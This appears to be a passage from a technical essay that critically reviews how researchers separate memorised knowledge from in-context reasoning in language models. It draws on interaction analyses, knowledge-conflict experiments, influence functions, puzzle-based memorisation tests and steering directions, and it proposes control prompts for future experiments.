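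The shrinkage should be greatest for high-order interactions, where Lou and colleagues found most of the elimination. The AND formula adds and subtracts 4 scores for a pair of words and 1,024 scores for a group of ten. If each score contains a small independent error, the error in the interaction is 2 times the error in a single score for the pair and 32 times for the group of ten.

Later studies confirm that high-order interactions are unstable. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 openly available models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In the examples they show where a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the sizeable interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. High-order interactions were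 the least stable, and low-order interactions were the most stable.

This instability can affect a reasoning share. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.6242 to 0.6076, and the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.5175 to −0.0594. If the capital letters were treated as the premise, Lou and colleagues' formula would give these two interactions a reasoning share of 34%, because it doesn't distinguish a change caused by capital letters from one caused by reasoning. That figure isn't typical, since Qin and colleagues chose the pair to contrast a stable interaction with an unstable one.

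Qin and colleagues also found that interactions became more stable when the prompt included a worked example, and that the first example usually helped most. A worked example shows the model what kind of task it has been given, without stating a fact from which the answer follows. A premise may also help partly by showing the model the kind of task, and the formulas would count the resulting changes as reasoning.

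*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how interactions change during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a finished model further on examples of good answers. Early in SFT, the models lost many interactions that tended to be of high order, were about half positive and half negative, and rarely appeared in other models. Zhang and colleagues call these interactions noise. The 2024 paper, which Quanshi Zhang also co-wrote, calls every interaction in the no-premise run "memory", including the noise. If the high-order interactions are mostly noise, a premise that removes them may not be correcting any memory.

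Lou and colleagues found mainly eliminations, whereas purely random interactions would produce more reversals than eliminations. This is some evidence that noise does not explain everything. It is weaker than it looks, because the search for the smallest total drives many interactions to zero or close to it, and any interaction that drops to exactly zero counts as eliminated.

The low chaotic shares are a better defence. They measure how far a prompt's interactions differ from the average of its ten versions, which roughly indicates noise. If the interactions for the question alone were equally noisy, noise would account for at most about 8 of the 39 to 45 percentage points of "reasoning". This doesn't necessarily contradict Qin and colleagues. They counted interactions, while the chaotic share gives more weight to the strongest ones, which may be steadier. Shen and colleagues found that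 the five strongest interactions in a sentence carried over to similar sentences better than the thirty strongest did.

Lou and colleagues never reworded the question without its premise, so they have no measure of noise in the no-premise run, which weakens this defence. The model's output may well vary more with small changes in wording when the prompt gives no information about Emily's job than when it has just described Caren's.

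Two additions to the experiment would settle much of this. The first is to average the no-premise interactions over several rewordings too, so that both runs are treated alike. The second is to apply the same formulas to a control premise, such as "Tom works as a doctor". The figures for the real premises would show very little if the control's reasoning share were also around 40%, but would be much more convincing if it were near 10%. No independent group appears to have tried either addition or repeated the original experiment, and the SJTU XAI Lab still cites the work as a preprint.

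## Does adding text change what the model recalls?

Lou and colleagues' formulas estimate memory's contribution from the no-premise run and use the same value for the full run. The weights are the same in both runs, but extra text in the prompt may change how much of their stored knowledge the model uses. Several experiments have added text to questions that a model could already answer, with recall increasing in some cases and decreasing in others.

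### Known facts that models stop using

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested six models, from the small Qwen2-7B to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions about single facts and kept the facts it got right. They then asked questions that depended on those facts, but added a text to the prompt and told the model to combine the text with its own knowledge.

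Suppose the known fact is that the earth is spherical. An irrelevant text might state that the earth orbits the sun, and a conflicting one that the earth is flat. A complementary text supplies a second fact needed to answer the question. For example, the text might state that Z-man was born on earth, and the question might be "What is the shape of the planet where Z-man was born?"

Cheng and colleagues report that the models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases. That figure covers only scientific knowledge, tested with biology questions, and it isn't specific to irrelevant text. For irrelevant text, the clearest numbers come from questions about facts such as a person's occupation. The table shows how often each model chose "unknown" on questions it had earlier answered correctly.

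| Model | Told to combine text and own knowledge | Told more firmly to use own knowledge | Told to write out own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

The models evidently still had access to most of the facts, since they almost stopped answering "unknown" when they had to write out what they knew, and most reached about 80% accuracy with the stronger instructions. The irrelevant text had mainly changed whether they used the facts. This affects the subtraction in the same way as forgetting would, so the premise effect understates what the model got from the premise.

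Part of the drop may come from the test itself. The questions had three options, one of them "unknown", so a model guessing between the other two would pass the first stage half the time, and some of its "known" facts would be lucky guesses. The irrelevant texts were also close to the topic. A question about one person's occupation came with text about other people's occupations. Such text looks as if it should contain the answer, so "unknown" is a fairly reasonable reply when it doesn't.

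Complementary text could also do harm. On the biology questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 23.9% of the time with no text and 62.7% of the time with a text that supplied part of what it needed. o1-preview chose "unknown" less often with the text, dropping from 65.8% to 46.1%. Cheng and colleagues read 200 of the Llama model's answers to questions it got right without the text but wrong with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options, and even stated that it had too little information. Without the text, models could work out the likely properties of a made-up animal such as a "dogcat" from its name, so the text displaced some reasoning based on the question's wording as well as recall.

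*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) treats this suppression as a baseline that affects every prompt with added text, and cites the 60% figure for all three kinds of knowledge in the earlier study, "regardless of relevance". This overstates the result, because Cheng and colleagues found that models used their knowledge better when the text was irrelevant than when it was complementary or conflicting, and that irrelevant text hardly affected o1-preview.

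Jeripity Venkata's own experiments put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before factual questions. They don't include irrelevant text. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The first two columns are based on about 450 questions and the last on 100.

| Model | Sentence, then question | Model answers first, then sees the sentence | Sentence in view, told to use own knowledge |
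|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

A single instruction brought back most of the answers that the sentence had displaced in the first three models, even though the sentence was still in the prompt. This again suggests that added text changes how a model uses its memory more than what it can recall. The numbers don't measure the loss of known facts, though, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any added text. Many of the answers that changed were wrong or uncertain to begin with. Well-known facts were harder to displace. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.7%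 of those about the most-viewed.

*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models departed further from what they knew when a contradicting passage came with an explanation, even on questions that called for their own knowledge. Repeating the evidence had a smaller effect.

Suppression also doesn't occur in every model. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.068 lower with text than without it, but two of the models showed no loss. Experimenters therefore can't correct for suppression by adding the same amount to every premise effect.

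### Which answer wins in a conflict?

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 openly available models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to find out when they favour memory and when they favour the prompt. A typical prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They recorded whether the model favoured "Warsaw" or "London", and did the same for 218 countries and for five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book.

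| What varied | Main result | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models gave the remembered answer more often (rank correlation 0.53) | In the Pythia models, the trend reversed for company headquarters |
| How common the country's name is in ordinary text | Memory was stronger for common names in 17 of the 31 models | No relation in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B |
| Further training of a finished model | Ministral-3 Instruct gave the remembered answer 20.9 points more often than its base model | Qwen3 gave it 12.7 points less often |
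| Wording of the question | Qwen3-14B's share of remembered answers ranged from 0% to 95% | The GPT-2 models changed by 7 to 16 points |

The wording of the question can strongly affect which answer the model favours. Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital after the question-and-answer wording above. With the same false statement and the same weights, it favoured the remembered capital in 95% of cases when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A two-run comparison uses the same question in both runs, so wording doesn't bias the subtraction directly, but a result from one wording may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour under another.

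A model that follows the prompt may also have no memory of the correct answer. When the prompt contained no false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters never produced the correct author of a book. Fouilhé and colleagues then compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong one that didn't appear in the prompt. For every model and every kind of fact, the right answer was more probable at least half the time. They conclude that the weights favour the correct answer even when the model can't produce it. Chance alone would give 50%, so only the scores well above that support this conclusion.

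If adding text can change what a model recalls, the model may have partly stored a fact even when it scores low without the premise. Adding the premise might then raise the score by making the fact easier to retrieve, without giving the model anything to reason from.

### Premises that help a model recall a fact

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of related and unrelated text in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models a factual question alone, and also after a fact of the same kind, a fact of a different kind or a single random word. None of the added text was meant to supply the answer.

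Any word that appeared in the added text became more likely as an answer, even when the added words were random. The increase was often by a factor of 10 to 100, though usually from a tiny starting probability. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect for whole sentences. When a prompt states "Paris is part of France" and then asks which country Tokyo is in, the model becomes more likely to reply with the sentence about Paris and less likely to reply with the correct sentence about Tokyo.

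The effect on the correct answer's logit, by contrast, depended on the topic of the added text. Unrelated text slightly lowered it in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas related text could raise it. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top continuations included "love" and "football". Adding "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" before the prompt shifted them to words such as "Spanish". Like the earlier sentence about the capital of France, the sentence about Russia only shows what kind of answer is expected, yet the subtraction would count the whole increase in the correct answer's logit as in-context reasoning.

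It may be possible to separate copying from recall inside a model. Niu and colleagues found that 3% to 10% of attention heads were associated with the boost to words in the added text. When they switched those heads off, the boost shrank sharply and the output resembled what the model produced with no added text. Switching off heads requires access to the model's internals, and it wouldn't remove the effect of a premise that helps recall.

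### Written reasoning as a source of cues

A model can also write its own cues. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose written reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing the weights: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most needed only one fact, such as who wrote a certain book, and all were closed-book, so the models had no documents or search engine.

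Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question in each setting and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Written reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the gain often grew with k. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, so splitting a problem into steps can't explain much of the gain. The reasoning must mostly have helped the models recall facts.

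To find out how, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with switching reasoning off, this raised the accuracy of a single answer from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing "Let me think." only once helped less, so the extra length itself was useful, probably because a model does more computation for each additional token, whatever the token is. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit declined once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

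The second explanation, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed any statement that gave the answer to the question. Then they switched reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts in the prompt. As a control, they supplied meaningless filler of about the same length. The facts helped considerably more than the filler. Removing every fact that mentioned the answer at all reduced this benefit but didn't eliminate it.

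For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning switched off, Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt included the list but not the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When filler of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king. The list acted as a premise that cued recall, but continuing a numbered list also takes some reasoning, so even this answer didn't come from memory alone.

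Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain to the recalled facts, but filler seems to explain more of the gain in single-answer accuracy than this implies. Normal reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9% accuracy on slightly smaller versions of the two sets, so repeating "Let me think." alone produced roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement. The evidence for the role of recalled facts comes mainly from pass@k over many samples.

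Recalled facts can also mislead the model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. They plotted the two success rates against each other, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Noise may explain part of the shortfall from 1, because some rates came from as few as ten samples, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line.

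### Memory and reasoning within one answer

A prompt might give the premise "Anna lives in the capital of France" and ask which city she lives in. A reasoning model may first write "The capital of France is Paris", which comes from its weights, and then "so Anna lives in Paris", which follows from the premise and the recalled fact. Once written, the recalled fact is part of the context, and the model processes it in the same way as the premise. In a longer answer, recall and in-context reasoning can alternate many times.

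The no-premise run mixes them too, because a reasoning model may fill in the missing premise from memory. The subtraction therefore compares two mixtures.

The log-odds score of the next word is also no longer suitable, because the next word merely opens the written reasoning. What matters is the probability of the final answer, averaged over everything the model might write first:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) · P(answer | prompt, trace)

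A trace is one complete piece of written reasoning, and the sum covers all possible traces. There are far too many to add up, so the experimenter samples some from each run and counts how often they end in the target answer. Suppose 30 of 100 traces do so without the premise and 80 of 100 with it. The log-odds are −0.85 and 1.39, so the premise effect is 2.23. Random sampling alone gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.65. If none or all of a run's sampled traces end in the target answer, the log-odds are infinite, and reporting the rates is simpler.

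The model needs to write new reasoning for each run. If the experimenter deleted the premise but kept the reasoning the model wrote after reading it, that reasoning would probably restate the premise, so the model would still have the information.

Both runs also need the same reasoning setting and a token limit high enough for the model to finish. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested 11 models on chemistry questions, with no documents and with all the relevant paragraphs. GLM 4.6 wrote an average of 3,071 tokens without documents and 752 with them, and sometimes reached the limit before giving an answer. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so a tight limit can make the documents look more useful than they are.

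Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the same test with written reasoning on and off, which gives all four combinations:

| | No documents | All relevant paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 37.5% | 68.1% | 30.6 points |
| Reasoning on | 39.8% | 73.3% | 33.5 points |

Reasoning added 2.3 points without the documents and 5.1 with them. An experimenter who turned on reasoning and added the documents at the same time would measure a gain of 35.8 points and wrongly credit all of it to the documents. The error would be much larger for some models, such as GPT-4o, whose accuracy with the same paragraphs rose from 56.3% to 78.1% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

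### A third run with an irrelevant premise

The usual way to allow for suppression is to add a third run, in which an irrelevant text of the same length takes the premise's place. Here are invented log-odds scores for the target answer:

| Text before the question | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73% |
| Irrelevant | −1.5 | 18% |
| Relevant premise | 2.0 | 88% |

The premise effect is 1.0 compared with no text and 3.5 compared with irrelevant text. The first figure measures how much adding the premise favours the answer, compared with asking the question alone. Someone deciding whether to add a document needs this figure. The second measures how much the premise's content contributes when the prompt would contain text of that length anyway. It is useful for a system that always fetches a document, or for a researcher testing whether the model uses what the text states.

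Neither figure necessarily equals the contribution of reasoning. The irrelevant text lowered the score by 2.5, but a relevant premise may suppress memory less. If it lowered memory's contribution by only 1.0, to 0, reasoning would contribute 2.0 to the full run, so the estimate of 1.0 would be too low and the estimate of 3.5 too high. The three runs can't show how much the relevant premise suppressed memory.

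The choice and position of the control text matter here too. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In Ministral-3 Base 3B, it fell by 38.8 percentage points. When they put the passage before the false statement, the share for Pythia-2.8B was about 41%. A careful experimenter would therefore try several irrelevant texts, put each one where the premise was, and report the range of results.

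Meaningless filler isn't neutral either. As a control for supplied facts, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the sentence "There is no factual information in the context," and their prompt told the model to ignore such a context and answer from its own knowledge. Similar instructions restored many answers in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so this control may prevent the suppression that an ordinary irrelevant passage would cause.

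Measuring how much of the effect comes from cued recall requires a text that contains the same cue but doesn't support the answer. An irrelevant text doesn't work because it has no cue. In the Anna example, the text could be "Tom lives in the capital of France", followed by "Anna lives in the city of". If this raised the probability of "Paris" nearly as much as the real premise did, most of the original effect would have come from the words "capital of France" prompting the model to recall Paris, rather than from the model working out where Anna lives.

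## Are learned reasoning patterns memory or reasoning?

Even when a premise doesn't help the model recall a fact, the model had to learn in training how to infer Emily's job from Caren's. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that "the reasoning logic itself is also memorized by the LLM", and conclude that memory and reasoning have no clear boundary in general. They therefore limit their study to memory that doesn't depend on the context and reasoning that does, which they consider easier to tell apart.

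This limit makes the measurement possible, but it settles the difficulty by definition. A learned reasoning pattern such as "colleagues have the same job" is in the weights during both runs. Without the premise, the prompt doesn't give Caren's job, so the pattern adds almost nothing to the score for "teacher". With the premise, it might add 5. The subtraction counts all 5 as reasoning, regardless of how the model acquired the pattern.

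The prompt about Anna, who lives in the capital of France, had a similar problem, because its premise only worked together with a memorised fact. An experimenter could rule out that fact by replacing France with an invented country whose capital the model can't know. Using invented names wouldn't rule out a learned pattern such as "colleagues have the same job", which applies to invented people as well as real ones.

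### Copying, association and rules

The premise "Caren works as a teacher" can make "teacher" more likely in at least three ways, the simplest of which is copying. Some attention heads, often called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the latest words and raise the probability of whatever followed them there. In Emily's prompt, "works as a" occurs twice and "teacher" follows it the first time, so these heads would raise the probability of "teacher" whatever the prompt said about Emily.

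*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* uses log-probabilities to measure copying, with the same subtraction used to calculate the premise effect. The resulting difference alone therefore can't show whether the model copied or reasoned.

The premise can also trigger a learned association. Colleagues often have the same job, but a school also employs cooks and caretakers, so "teacher" is a good guess about Emily but doesn't follow from the premise. If 60% of Caren's colleagues were teachers, the best estimate for "teacher" would be 0.60, which is a premise effect of 3.35 from a starting probability of 0.05. The effect of 5.14 in the earlier example would then be too large, and a model could get a higher "reasoning" score by being overconfident.

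Finally, the model can apply a rule that would also work on new content. In the train prompt, a three-day journey that starts on a Friday ends on a Monday, and a model that can count days could work out the arrival day for any starting day and journey length. The Emily prompt can't test this because it states no rule from which "teacher" follows.

Control prompts can distinguish a copier, an associator and a rule-follower. The table gives invented premise effects on "teacher" for one imaginary model of each kind. The copier repeats job words it has just seen. The associator predicts the same job for colleagues, whatever else the prompt states. The rule-follower does so by default, but not when the prompt states a different rule. In each row the first sentence is the premise, and every prompt ends with "Emily works as a".

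| Prompt | Copier | Associator | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caren works as a teacher. Emily is the colleague of Caren. | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Caren teaches students at school. Emily is the colleague of Caren. | 0.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Caren works as a teacher. Emily has never met Caren. | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Caren works as a teacher. Zorbs are people who have the same job. Emily is the zorb of Caren. | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
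| Caren works as a teacher. Colleagues here work in pairs of one teacher and one nurse. Emily is the colleague of Caren. | 2.2 | 2.2 | −2.9 |

The original prompt gives the same result for all three models. The second prompt, whose premise is one of Lou and colleagues' paraphrases, removes the word "teacher", which distinguishes the copier from the other two models. The third keeps the word but removes any reason to apply it to Emily. "Zorb" is a made-up relation, so the model can't have learned in training what zorbs have in common and has to use the definition. The last prompt reverses the usual pattern, and a model that follows it should switch to "nurse".

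A real model probably mixes all three, and the controls are imperfect. Niu and colleagues found that models boosted words that appeared in the prompt significantly more when the added text was false. Copying therefore depends partly on what a sentence means, so a control with a false or odd premise may overstate how much copying the original premise causes.

Models learn to copy from their context through training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares the usual type of attention, which can access every earlier word, with a type that needs less computation and compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Ordinary training taught a model with the usual attention to copy from its context but didn't reliably teach a comparable model with the compressed type. Training that included more repeated sentences narrowed the gap without changing the model's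 design. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on sequences of balanced brackets, which contain no facts, before their ordinary training. This raised accuracy on a test of finding one item in a long context from 10% to 98%.

It is more useful to distinguish learned answers from learned ways of working them out than to count everything learned in training as memory. Under that broader definition, copying a word from the prompt would also be memory, and nothing would be left to call reasoning.

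### Which training documents matter

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues addressed this question by looking at the training data in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems that involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations. The models wrote out their working.

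For each answer, Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pieces of training text by influence, meaning how much the answer's log-probability would change if training had given a piece slightly more weight. The exact way to find out is to retrain the model without that piece, which is the two-run comparison applied to training data instead of a prompt. Retraining for every piece would cost far too much, so they estimated the result:

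influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇f measures how the answer's log-probability responds to small changes in the weights, and ∇L measures the same for the model's error on the training text. H describes the curvature of the error over all the training data around the final weights. To check the estimate, the researchers removed the most influential examples from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

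Text that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though their numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues also wrote control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation either. The shared influence therefore came mainly from the solution method, though some seemed to come from how the steps were laid out.

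They then searched the 500 most influential pieces for each question. For the smaller model, these contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps lower in the ranking, so the answers weren't simply missing from the data. Text that showed how to do the calculation did rank highly. Formulas or code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's.

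The search for answers is weaker evidence than the correlations. Many of the factual questions were obscure, such as the year a particular library opened, while 3 × 7 = 21 must appear in a huge number of documents. Even if the model had memorised the product, removing one of those documents would change little, so none of them would rank highly.

Ruis and colleagues also examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data. They acknowledge that the sample could miss rare but very influential documents, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their estimate treats the attention heads as fixed, so it can't show how the models learned to copy.

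For these tasks, the models seem to have stored mostly methods. This supports Lou and colleagues' remark that the reasoning logic is memorised, but "memorised" is misleading because a stored method can solve new problems. A stored formula for slopes gives a correct answer for two points that have never appeared together in any document, which a stored answer can't do. This hasn't been tested for looser patterns, such as the one about colleagues.

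### Memorised puzzles and new ones

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement about Ben would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. A program can generate such puzzles, change one statement and work out the new solution, which makes it easier to tell whether a model memorised an answer or derived it.

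Xie and colleagues measure memorisation by how often a model solves a puzzle but fails a slightly altered version:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that it still solves after the change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after the change, the score is 0.90 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.50. The formula includes accuracy because a model that solves none of the original puzzles has no correct answers to lose after the change.

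An unreliable reasoner would also get a positive score. Suppose a model has memorised nothing but makes random slips, so that it solves any puzzle with probability 0.7. It would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Random slips should affect training puzzles and new ones equally, but Xie and colleagues found generally higher scores on the training puzzles, so the models had memorised some of them.

They trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini further, mostly on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. On the hardest training puzzles, which had eight people, the score reached about 0.5. Changing a puzzle's logic reduced performance more than changing its wording, with one exception described below.

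The same training also made the models better at puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost no eight-person puzzles beforehand. After seeing 10,000 of them with only the final answers and no working, it solved 52% of new ones. Llama3-8B even improved when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, and repeating stored answers can't explain that. (GPT-4o-mini improved only when no more than about half of the answers were wrong.)

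Memorisation and generalisation grew together. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, its memorisation score rose, but it failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved when they were changed. Both can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy. For example, a model that solves 20% of the puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change scores 0.16. If it later solves 90% and fails half of those after a change, it scores 0.45, although it has become more consistent.

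The exception was a rewording in which knights always lied and knaves always told the truth. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero. This puzzle resembles the control prompt in which colleagues have different jobs, because both prompts state a rule that contradicts a learned association. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as truthful.

However, the models may have scored near zero without failing at the logic. Swapping the labels reverses the correct answer for every person, so a model that repeated the stored answer would get everyone wrong. A model that correctly worked out who was lying but then called the liars knaves out of habit would also get everyone wrong. Random guessing would do better, since it solves one in eight three-person puzzles. The result is good evidence that a learned association can override a stated rule, but it doesn't show at which step this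 happens.

Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which training puzzles a model would still solve after the puzzles were changed. They scored each predictor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random puzzle the model still solves above a random one it doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictors using features of the text scored 0.63 to 0.79. Those using Llama3-8B's internal activity scored at most 0.70, on puzzles where text features scored 0.63. If the models switched between two distinct modes, these predictors mostly failed to detect it.

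### An internal direction for reasoning

Other researchers have looked for such modes inside the model. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. While reading a question, a model represents it internally as a long list of numbers. Hong and colleagues averaged these lists over questions that needed reasoning and subtracted the average over questions that needed recall. This difference defines a direction in the model's internal space, and the questions' positions along it separated the two groups well across six datasets.

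GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, needed on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along the direction in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues then changed the models' internal numbers as the models answered questions. They shifted these numbers further towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for recall questions, after tuning the strength of the shift on separate questions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. The other gains on reasoning questions ranged from zero to 9.3 percentage points.

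The main weakness is that the direction separates kinds of question, which may not correspond to how the model answers them. A model that has memorised the answer to a school mathematics problem might still represent it as a mathematics problem. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this type of direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematics questions and 200 factual questions of roughly matched length. The direction sorted 99.75% of them correctly, but a simple classifier based only on which words each question contained sorted 96% correctly. The direction may therefore mostly reflect vocabulary.

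Nabi also compared the original model with a version that other developers had trained by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. When he recalculated the direction for the new model, it still separated the questions almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.453, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Using the old direction to measure "reasoning" in the new model would therefore give incorrect measurements.

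*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader criticism, based on deductive, inductive and abductive tasks rather than on recall. A simple classifier that read Qwen3-14B's internal activations identified the type of task with 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed information about each question's dataset and two other features of format, accuracy fell to chance. But each type of task came from a single dataset, so removing the dataset information also removed the information that identified the task type. Accuracy therefore had to fall even if the model represented different types of reasoning.

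Their steering experiment is more informative. Pushing the model along the supposed reasoning directions recovered 40.0% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gains from steering need a comparison with random directions before they count as evidence for a particular direction.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models (2025)* reports that switching off some parts of a model reduced factual accuracy and left reasoning intact, while switching off other parts did the opposite. It used only 30 questions of each kind. The reasoning questions were linguistic puzzles, so these parts may specialise in a kind of question rather than in recall or reasoning.

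Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing GSM8K problems with GSM-Symbolic, which changes their numbers and other details. Pushing the models away from the reasoning side reduced accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals, as expected if the models had memorised some of the originals. But the altered problems could also be harder, in which case any disturbance would reduce accuracy on them more. A test closer to the two-run comparison would keep the question fixed, change only the premise, and check whether the model's position along the direction changes for the real premise but not for the "never met" control.

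### Where to draw the line

One position is that applying a learned rule to new facts is reasoning, wherever the rule came from. A pupil who has memorised the steps of long division still has to calculate when dividing two new numbers. Ruis and colleagues' results fit this view well, and so does *Procedural Pretraining*, because its models learned a skill from data that contained no facts. This view is also the closest to Lou and colleagues' practice, because it lets an experimenter count a learned pattern's contribution as reasoning.

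But "repeat the last job mentioned" is also a learned rule, and the copier applies it to new facts. To exclude the copier, this position has to require that the answer depend on what the prompt says about Emily. An experimenter who accepts this position should therefore subtract the effect in the "never met" control from the original premise effect, which leaves 0.1 for the copier and 4.9 for each of the other two models in the table. The associator still counts as reasoning, even though it would call Emily a teacher when the prompt implies that she is a nurse.

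On a stricter view, a pattern counts as reasoning only if it carries over to unfamiliar content. Xie and colleagues treat memorisation as a failure to do this, as do Hong and colleagues. By this standard, the effect of 5.1 in the original prompt is not enough to establish that a model reasons. Only the rule-follower qualifies, because it alone answers correctly for both the made-up relation and the reversed rule.

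This position needs a list of the changes that a pattern must survive to count as reasoning, and the choice of changes is partly arbitrary. Xie and colleagues' models did well on puzzles with a new number of people but badly on puzzles with swapped roles, so they would pass one test of reasoning and fail another. Failure can also mean that the new version is harder, since even people who can reason find it confusing to call liars knights. Carrying over to new cases isn't enough to show reasoning, because the associator's pattern works for any pair of names. A reasoning pattern must also stop when the prompt removes the reason for it.

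No control can remove everything a model learned in training, because an untrained model couldn't answer at all. Even to use the definition of a made-up word such as "zorb", a model must have learned how definitions work. The controls can therefore show only how general a learned pattern is.

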